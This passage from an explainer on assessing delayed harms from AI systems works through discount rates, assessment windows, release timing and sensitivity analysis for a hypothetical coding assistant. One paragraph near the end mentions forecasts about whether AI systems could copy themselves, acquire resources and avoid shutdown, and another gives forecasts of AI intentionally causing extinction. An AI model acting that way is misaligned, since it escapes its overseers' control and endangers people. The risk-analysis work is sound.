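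Growing wealth also raises the dollar value of a life, because richer people will pay more to avoid a death. If that value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the weight given to a death falls by only about 1% for each year it lies ahead. An assessor who discounts at 3% but uses today's value for every future death gives later deaths too little weight.

### Official rates in the United States and the United Kingdom

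US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), when they compare the costs and benefits of regulations. OMB revised the circular in November 2023 and applied the new version to proposed rules from March 2024. It rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

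The discount rates for US regulations are therefore 3% and 7% again. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 3% rate is for effects on consumption and the 7% rate for effects on investment. The 2023 version had a central rate of 2% and replaced the 7% rate with what *Circular A-4* (2025) calls the shadow price of capital, a method that converts lost investment into lost consumption before discounting.

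The US has a separate set of discount rates for cost-effectiveness studies, which compare ways of reaching the same goal. In March, OMB (2026) set these at 1.1% for three-year projects, rising to 2.0% for projects of 20 years or more. Someone who quotes "the OMB discount rate" could therefore mean anything from 1.1% to 7%.

The equivalent UK guidance is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013). On 28 October 2026, the Treasury changed its approach to discounting in the guidance and cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

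For standard projects, Freeman and Groom recommended discount rates of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. For projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparation, they proposed starting at 1.5%, because such projects help most when people are poorest. A safeguard against a large AI disaster might qualify. If it did, preventing a $100M loss 20 years from now would be worth $74M today at the 1.5% rate, instead of $55M at 3%.

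Government guidance can also combine discounting with a cut-off. Under the previous UK rules, HM Treasury lowered the discount rate in steps from 3.5% to 2.5% for later years and limited present-value calculations to 125 years. A loss in year 125 therefore counted at about 2.7% of its full value, and any later loss was left out.

Private companies don't have to use any of these rates. A company may require a 10% return on its own projects because that is what its investors want, but that isn't a reason to discount harm to customers at 10%.

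### What discounting does to channel B

An attacker can use a flaw on any day of the year, so it is simpler to discount continuously, with a weight of *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> for harm after *t* years. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, as assumed for channel B, the share of harm that remains after discounting is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}\,e^{-t/m}\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+rm}$$

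The table applies this to the $50M from channel B. The totals also include $10M from channel A and $3M from channel C, which are not discounted because both arise within the year. The last two columns show the results if attackers took 40 years on average to use a flaw.

| Weighting | Share of B kept, 4-year mean | Total | Share of B kept, 40-year mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $63M | 100% | $63M |
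| 2% a year | 92.6% | $59.3M | 55.6% | $40.8M |
| 3% a year | 89.3% | $57.6M | 45.5% | $35.7M |
| 7% a year | 78.1% | $52.1M | 26.3% | $26.2M |
| One-year cut-off | 22.1% | $24.1M | 2.5% | $14.2M |

With four-year delays, the assistant exceeds the $30M limit on expected harm at every official discount rate. Only a rate above 48% a year would bring the total under the limit. The one-year cut-off brings it well below the limit, because it reduces channel B as much as an 88% discount rate would. Few people would defend that rate, but a one-year assessment window with the same effect can go unquestioned.

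For harms that arrive within a few years, assessors should spend very little time on the discount rate. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% lowers the total by about $7M, while a one-year cut-off lowers it by $39M. Uncertainty about the delay also matters more than the rate. Mean delays of two and eight years fit the first year's losses equally well, but even at 7% they give channel B present values of $25M and $60M. A security audit that narrowed this range would be far more useful than another argument about time preference. Removing the 0.5% for pure time preference from a 3% rate only raises the share of channel B kept after discounting from 89.3% to 90.9%.

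With a 40-year mean delay, the discount rate can decide the result. The assistant fails the rule at 3% and passes at 7%, so an assessor who follows current US guidance could reach either result. The total crosses $30M at a rate of about 4.9%. When harms are this slow, the assessor needs to justify the rate, and the justification should refer to who suffers the harm and how.

A common shortcut is to discount all the harm as if it arrived after the average delay. With a mean delay of 40 years and a 7% discount rate, this keeps only 6% of the harm from channel B instead of 26%. The shortcut leaves out the flaws that attackers use early, which account for most of the present value.

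### When the rate itself is uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the discount rate should make people give the distant future more weight. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A harm in 100 years has a weight of 0.368 at 1% and 0.001 at 7%, so its average weight is 0.184. At the average rate of 4%, its weight would be 0.018.

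This is another example of Jensen's inequality, because the weight falls more and more slowly as the rate rises. At long horizons the 7% rate adds almost nothing to the average weight, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1% rate.

| Years until the harm | Weight at 4% | Average of the weights at 1% and 7% | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
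| 50 | 0.135 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.068 | 1.3% |

The uncertainty has to persist to lower the long-term rate much. If the rate switched at random between 1% and 7% every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the weight after 100 years would be 0.019. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in UK consumption since 1830 were likewise too small and short-lived to justify a much lower long-term rate. Only the possibility that growth stays low for a very long time could do so, and they estimate that this lowers the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

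OMB used a similar method in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4. The *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) describes simulating 100,000 possible paths for the discount rate and averaging the discount factors, the weights each path gives to each future year. The resulting yearly rate started at 2.0% and fell to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. These rates lapsed when OMB withdrew the revision.

The main objection comes from the economist Christian Gollier. Weitzman's calculation converts future harm into today's money and averages the results. One could instead average what a dollar invested today will be worth in 100 years. At 1% it grows to $2.72 and at 7% to $1,097, an average of about $550. By this method, a dollar invested today covers $550 of harm in 100 years, which implies a weight of only 0.0018 for harm at that date. The uncertainty is the same, but the higher rate now dominates the average, so the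 future gets *less* weight than at 4%.

Neither average is right as it stands, because a dollar isn't equally valuable in both futures. Low interest rates tend to go with slow growth, so people in the low-rate future are poorer and a given loss hurts them more. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that once the calculation allows for this, the long-run rate does decline towards its lowest possible value, provided the uncertainty persists. That seems a good answer when the uncertainty is about economic growth, but it doesn't settle much if the 1% and the 7% come from two people who disagree about ethics.

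This argument makes little difference for Channel B, where the mean delay is four years. Averaging the results for discount rates of 1% and 7% keeps 87.1% of the harm, and using a single rate of 4% keeps 86.2%.

### Counting climate damage to 2300

The social cost of carbon is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and estimating it involves much longer delays. The usual models simulate the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne, then discount the yearly differences in damages and add them up. The estimates that US agencies have used stop in 2300.

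The share of damage left out by stopping at 2300 depends on how fast the damage grows compared with the discount rate. Suppose an extra tonne of emissions causes the same damage every year forever. At a discount rate of 2%, the years after 2300 contribute only 0.4% of the present value. If the damage instead grows with the economy at 1.5% a year, they contribute about 25%. At a 3% discount rate with the same growth, they contribute under 2%. An assessor who combines discounting with a distant cut-off should do this calculation before claiming that the cut-off is harmless.

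Nobody can forecast incomes or population in 2250 with any confidence, so newer carbon models run thousands of possible futures with different paths for population, growth and emissions. They use lower discount rates in futures where growth is slow. This handles the problem Gollier raised, because the harm in each future is weighted to fit how rich people are in it. An AI risk assessor could use the same structure for a harm such as the loss of reviewing skill, but AI has nothing comparable to the physical equations that connect emissions to warming in climate models.

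### Waiting when harm can't be undone

A discount rate doesn't distinguish mistakes that people can correct from those they can't. Freeman and Groom say that "real options" methods suit irreversible effects, such as extinction or lock-in, better than standard discounting. These methods put a value on keeping a choice open while evidence arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year.

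Suppose the companies can release the coding assistant to everyone now or wait a year. All figures are invented present values.

- Using it in the first year brings $20M of benefits, and using it in later years brings $100M.
- There is a 20% chance that the assistant has a serious hidden problem. If it does, a full release causes $400M of damage that nobody can reverse, even by withdrawing the assistant later.

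The expected damage is $80M, so releasing now is worth 20 + 100 − 80 = $40M. Suppose a year of further testing would certainly reveal whether the assistant is safe. The companies could wait, lose the first year's $20M, and release the assistant only if it is safe, which is worth 80% of $100M, or $80M. Waiting is better by $40M, even though the companies are risk-neutral and releasing now has a positive expected value. An assessor who compared releasing now only with never releasing the assistant would miss this option and recommend the release.

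The gain comes from the companies being able to act on what they learn. If they treated the damage as a certain $80M, they would see nothing to learn and would release the assistant immediately. Henry argued that replacing an uncertain outcome with its average makes irreversible decisions look better than they are.

Waiting also means losing benefits, which people who worry about AI risk sometimes leave out. In this example, waiting avoids a 20% chance of a $300M net loss, which is worth $60M, but gives up $20M of benefits. If the first year's benefits were $80M, perhaps because the assistant also repairs old flaws in hospital software, releasing now would be worth $100M and waiting still only $80M. Some losses from delay are also irreversible, since a hospital can't undo an attack that happened while a repair was waiting for approval.

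The value of waiting also depends on what the companies will learn. Let *d* be the chance that a year of testing reveals a problem that exists, and suppose the tests never raise a false alarm. In millions of dollars, waiting is worth

$$80 - 60(1-d) = 20 + 60d$$

Waiting is worth more than the $40M from releasing now only if *d* is above one third, and *d* may be lower for slow harms. If a flaw had channel B's delays and testers could find it only by watching for a first attack, *d* would be 22% after a year. Waiting would then be worth about $33M, so releasing now would be better. Waiting is therefore a poor plan for harms that take years to appear, unless the companies spend the year on an audit or something else that finds problems faster.

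Some problems appear only when people use the system, so delaying release would not reveal them. A small release may then be the best choice. If a tenth of the users get the assistant in the first year, and that is enough to reveal any problem, the plan is worth about $76M. The companies gain $2M in the first year. There is an 80% chance that they then earn the full $100M, and a 20% chance that they suffer $40M of irreversible damage but keep $10M of later benefits from the users who already have the assistant.

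This works only if the damage scales with the number of users. It wouldn't help if the release included the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy can make more.

### Effects that last until something cancels them

Some irreversible effects may eventually end. An insecure default setting that spreads through an industry, for example, does damage every year until a new standard replaces it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models effects in a similar way to ask whether trying to improve the very distant future is worth more than helping people now. In the model, an intervention's effect lasts until an outside event cancels it, and such events occur at a constant average rate.

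If the effect does *v* of harm a year and the yearly cancellation rate is *q*, it lasts 1/*q* years on average and the expected total is *v*/*q*. With a discount rate *r*, the total becomes

$$\frac{v}{q+r}$$

Take a harm of $1M a year, and suppose the assessors consider three cancellation rates equally likely.

| Yearly cancellation rate | Average duration | Total without discounting | Total at 2% |
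|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $10M | $8.3M |
| 1% | 100 years | $100M | $33.3M |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | $10bn | $49.8M |
| Average of the three totals | | $3.37bn | $30.5M |

Without discounting, almost 99% of the expected harm comes from the scenario with the lowest cancellation rate. The mathematics is the same as in Weitzman's argument because a cancellation rate shrinks later effects just as a discount rate does. Using the average cancellation rate, about 3.7%, would give a total harm of only $27M.

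This makes the undiscounted result very fragile. If the assessors gave even a 1% probability to a rate of one in a million a year, that possibility alone would add $10bn to the estimate. Experience can't easily rule out such a low rate. By the rule of three, a thousand years without a cancelling event would suggest that the rate is below about 0.3% a year, but would set no lower limit. Tarsney recognises that the case for focusing on the distant future may rest on small probabilities of enormous effects, and some people reasonably refuse to base decisions on those.

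Discounting at 2% removes most of this sensitivity, because a harm of $1M a year then totals at most $50M, however long it lasts. It does this by giving very little weight to anyone living more than two centuries from now, so the objection to pure time preference again applies in full to harms to people.

A better way to limit the total is to find a reason the cancellation rate can't be very low. Insecure software has one, because companies eventually replace their programs. If they replace 5% of the affected programs each year, the undiscounted harm comes to about $20M. Nobody knows how low the rate could be for the weakening of courts or elections.

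## Testing whether the decision depends on the method, and reporting it

The coding assistant's expected harm ranges from $24M to $107M, depending on the method. Before the companies decide on a wider release, the assessors can do a sensitivity analysis, comparing these results to find which assumptions change the decision. Except where a row in the table differs, the assessors use a mean delay of four years for channel B (the security flaws), count harm without a time limit, and don't discount it.

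| Release rule | Assumption | Result | Does the assistant pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm below $30M | One-year assessment window | $24.1M | Yes |
| | All later harm counted | $63.0M | No |
| | Channel B discounted at 2% a year | $59.3M | No |
| | Channel B discounted at 7% a year | $52.1M | No |
| | Mean delay of 2 years, same first-year losses | $41.1M | No |
| | Mean delay of 8 years, same first-year losses | $107.1M | No |
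| Chance of a loss above $1bn below 1 in 10,000, for channel C alone | Tail index of 1.5 | 1 in 3,160 | No |
| | Tail index of 2.5 | 1 in 31,600 | Yes |
| | Losses capped at $1bn | Zero | Yes |

Under the $30M rule, changing the assessment window reverses the decision. Increasing the mean delay from two to eight years adds $66M to the total, but the total exceeds the limit even at two years. With the same first-year losses, the assistant would pass only if the mean delay were less than about 11 months. The assessors can therefore reject the assistant without knowing the exact delay, although a company setting money aside for compensation would still want to know it.

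The pass with a one-year window is also fragile, because it would become a fail if the tail index for channel C (the one large incident) were below about 1.13.

For the $1bn rule, the decision changes at a tail index of 2, and ten past incidents would be too few to show which side of 2 the true index is on. With the cap, the assistant passes by definition, but only if the rule ignores the other channels. If the rule covers total losses, channels A and B contribute about $60M, so an incident that costs $940M is enough to break the limit. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,880, with or without the cap.

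Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter. Suppose a scanner repairs half of the remaining dangerous flaws after the first year. This alone lowers expected harm to $43.5M. A two-year mean delay alone gives $41.1M, and a 7% discount rate alone gives $52.1M. All three together give $30.7M. If the scanner repaired 60% of the flaws in that combination, the total would be $29.3M and the assistant would pass. So the assessors should also test sets of favourable assumptions that could plausibly hold at the same time, and sets of unfavourable ones.

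### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

The window can also change how much people seem to disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them "concerned" about AI and half sceptics. The concerned participants were experts found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, and two were experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts.

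The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. At the end of the project, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

A separate survey covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

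| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up to the totals.)

Comparing the 20% and 0.12% directly with the 40% and 30% would be misleading, because both the definition and the window have changed. With the deadline still at 2100, the wider definition reduces the ratio between the groups from about 170 to under five, although the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the window to 1,000 years then reduces the gap to 10 points. Only this second step is fair evidence about the effect of the window, because it counts the same outcomes in both windows.

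The sceptics forecast more harm after 2100 than the concerned group, partly because the concerned group had already assigned much of their probability to the years before 2100. But even if no harm occurs before 2100, the medians imply roughly a 5% chance of harm in the following century for the concerned group and 13% for the sceptics.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about delay. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and robotics and companies' adoption of new technology to move slowly. Delay doesn't explain everything, though. The groups' median forecasts for AI intentionally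 causing human extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The groups were small, the organisers chose people who disagreed, and nobody can check a forecast for 3023. Participants on both sides said they could not confidently predict such distant events.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts. Most of them expect artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A later round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This threshold differs from those in the 2023 project, so a different answer wouldn't necessarily mean that opinions had changed.

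### Comparing several models

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that assessors should expect to use several risk models instead of one. One reason is that different decisions need different models. Checking a limit requires a model that gives clear results near that limit, while choosing a safeguard requires one that represents the causes of harm well.

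Another reason is that comparing models built on different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on how to rank interventions may be more useful than an accurate total. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage, yet the same safeguard could prevent the most harm in both.

The table below applies that test to three possible safeguards for the coding assistant. The first three columns of figures use different mean delays and count all later harm. The last column uses a one-year window.

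| Safeguard | Harm prevented, 2-year delay | 4-year delay | 8-year delay | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner that repairs half of the remaining flaws after year one | $8.5M | $19.5M | $41.5M | $0 |
| Faster recovery that halves the damage from outages | $5M | $5M | $5M | $5M |
| Access limits that halve the chance of a large incident | $1.5M | $1.5M | $1.5M | $1.5M |

The scanner ranks first whatever the delay. If the safeguards cost about the same and the companies can afford only one, they can choose the scanner without knowing whether total harm is $41M or $107M. But with a one-year window the scanner ranks last, because all the harm it prevents would occur after the first year.

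This ranking is based only on expected harm. Access limits rank last in most columns, but they are the only one of these safeguards that reduces the chance of a loss above $1bn.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if the models share assumptions. All three delay models here use exponential delays and the same first-year losses, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Models from separate teams would be a better check. Workshop participants suggested an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from independently developed climate models. They also warned that governments that prefer low estimates have pressured the panel, and AI developers would have similar incentives.

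Jackson and colleagues also discuss averaging the models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models with better predictive records. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the coding assistant's first-year losses don't favor one delay over another. Equal weights would give an average of $70.4M, which is less informative than the three separate totals.

Adding more models doesn't help if they all leave out the same harms. Workshop participants warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers include only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can't justify a pass, since the omitted scenarios could add more risk. The estimate may not even be a lower bound, because it could be too high if the modellers overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

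### Updating the estimate after release

Any of these estimates can become outdated. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. When new information arrives, the people who maintain the model can check which assumptions it affects.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose updating the estimate continually while a system is in use. They define risk as expected harm over a stated period, and divide it between the system's datasets (*D*), hardware (*H*) and models or algorithms (*M*):

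$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}$$

These risks aren't directly observable, so CENTRY maintains a probability distribution for the risk from each component. It bases the starting distributions on ratings of the components, then repeats four steps.

1. Predict the next interactions between the AI system and its surroundings.
2. Measure the "surprise", the difference between the prediction and what happened.
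3. Infer which component's risk could explain the difference.
4. Update the model and the policy for adjusting the system.

A separate part of the model tracks fast changes in behaviour. This is meant to stop CENTRY from treating one unusual afternoon as a lasting increase in risk.

Each component also has a risk budget, which limits how much risk it may contribute. For example, the companies might divide their $30M limit into $20M for the AI model, $5M for datasets and $5M for hardware. If the estimate for the model rose to $22M, CENTRY could change how the assistant uses that model, even if the total stayed below $30M.

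Banerjee and Raju support their proposal with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. The topics of the proofs include whether a system stays within its budget, how quickly CENTRY detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm. Each result depends on stated assumptions, so a company would need to check that its own system satisfies them. Banerjee and Raju call the three-part division a "deliberately restricted first approximation", and users can add other sources of risk, such as human oversight or external tools.

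CENTRY seems better suited to changes in a system's behaviour than to deferred harm. In channel B, the assistant may behave exactly as predicted when it writes a flaw into a program, and the break-in happens years later, when the assistant no longer works on that program. Unless someone feeds records of break-ins back into CENTRY, there may be no surprise to explain. CENTRY also defines risk only as expected harm, so a budget on expected harm can't enforce the $1bn rule.

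Assessors also learn little about rare events from frequent updating, unless one happens. Suppose they again think that the yearly chance of a large incident is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, an average of 1%. After a year without an incident, the average falls only to 0.99%. If an incident occurs, the odds become nine to one in favour of the higher figure, and the average rises to 1.64%. The assessors therefore have good reason to review the limits on the assistant after a single incident, but little reason to relax them after a year without one.

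Rosenberg and colleagues' participants also struggled to find an early observation that would settle their long-range disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely change their forecast.

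### What a report should state

A report should give a reviewer enough information to repeat the main calculations and see what would change the decision. The table lists this information for the coding assistant, with a sign of poor work for each item.

| What to state | Entry for the coding assistant | Sign that the assessors did it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Both windows | Evaluation window of one year; assessment window with no time limit, for all harm caused by that year's use | The two windows are the same length and the report gives no reason |
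| Harms left out | Loss of reviewing skill: not estimated, probably largest after year three | There is no list, or it contains only trivial harms |
| Delay assumptions | Exponential with a mean of four years; results also given for two and eight years | The mean comes only from harms that people have already discovered |
| Tail assumptions | Tail index of 1.5, minimum loss of $100M, no cap; results also given for 1.1 and 2.5 | A cap falls exactly at the limit, or a few incidents produce one tail index with no range |
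| Exceedance curve | For channel C, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 for a loss above $100M, 1 in 3,160 above $1bn and 1 in 100,000 above $10bn | The report gives only an average, or the curve stops at the largest loss on record |
| Results that reverse the decision | A one-year window passes the $30M rule; a tail index above 2 passes the $1bn rule | The assessors varied only inputs that couldn't change the decision |
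| Observations that trigger a review | Any large incident; break-in losses above $26M by the end of year two; a much cheaper way to search old code for flaws | The only trigger is a calendar date, or nobody is responsible for watching |

The trigger is set at $26M to allow for chance. Under the three delay assumptions, predicted break-in losses by the end of year two range from $17.8M to $20.8M. If each break-in costs about $500,000, chance could easily add another $4M, so a $21M trigger would cause many unnecessary reviews. The assessors should also set a separate trigger for losses that companies discover late, since a low total may only mean that nobody has noticed the break-ins yet.

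A reviewer with little time should start with the results that reverse the decision. If the report lists none, the reviewer can change the window and the tail index and recalculate the totals, which takes a few minutes when the formulas are available. The reviewer should also ask when the assessors chose the window. A dated plan from before the evaluation is much better evidence than an explanation written after the results.

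Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how stable the results are when different experts supply the estimates. If the same inputs remain the most important, the model is at least consistent with itself. It could still be inaccurate, because all the experts could have left out the same path to harm. Trials can test individual parts of a model by measuring how much AI actually helps people and comparing that with the model's assumptions, as the trial with biology novices did.

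Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to check, challenge or extend them with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit the same developer's models. For example, a consultant who chose the four-year delay would have a reason to defend it.

Publishing everything could also help attackers. Workshop participants preferred to share general findings widely and give sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. For the coding assistant, the companies could publish the three channels, both windows and the results that reverse the decision, but keep the locations of unfixed flaws confidential. The public could then follow the argument but not repeat every calculation, so at least one independent reviewer would need access to the full version.

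Developers may also fear legal action if they disclose a risk before they have a solution. The workshop discussed "safe harbour" rules, which would protect people who report such risks in good faith. These rules seem especially useful for slow harms, because an early warning can leave time to prevent the damage. But the protection would need clear limits, or a company could use disclosure to escape responsibility for a problem it never tried to solve.

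### The problem of false precision

Some readers will object that long-range estimates are more precise than the evidence allows. A total of $63.0M looks like a measurement, but it depends heavily on an assumed delay. Workshop participants warned that a complicated model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. People may also quote a reported number without its range.

The usual reply is that leaving a harm out assigns it a value of zero. The one-year total of $24.1M looks as precise as the $63.0M total, but it leaves out $38.9M of later harm. This reply is convincing for channel B, because the assessors have data on how long older flaws survived, and even a rough estimate is closer to the truth than zero.

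The reply is less convincing for a harm such as the loss of reviewing skill, for which the assessors have no comparable data. Counting the harm as zero is probably wrong, but that doesn't justify inventing a figure of $20M. The assessors can instead calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. With a one-year window, the assistant is $5.9M below its limit. If the companies have 1,000 programs, that is about $5,900 per program, or 59 hours of extra work at $100 an hour. An experienced programmer may be able to judge whether weaker reviewing skills would cost more than that, even if nobody can estimate the exact amount.

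Reporting a rounded estimate with a range, such as "about $60M, and plausibly between $40M and $110M", is also more honest than reporting "$63.0M", and it leads to the same decision. The exact figures can go in an appendix for readers who want to check the arithmetic.

Some long-range numbers shouldn't go into a total. The sceptics' 20% for the years 2200 to 3023 is useful for showing what a forecast that ends in 2100 leaves out, but the assessors shouldn't multiply it by a dollar loss and add the result to the cost of outages. If they can't say whether a harm is likely to exceed the amount that would change the decision, they should write "unknown, and possibly large enough to matter". The companies then have to decide whether to release the assistant with that entry in the report.
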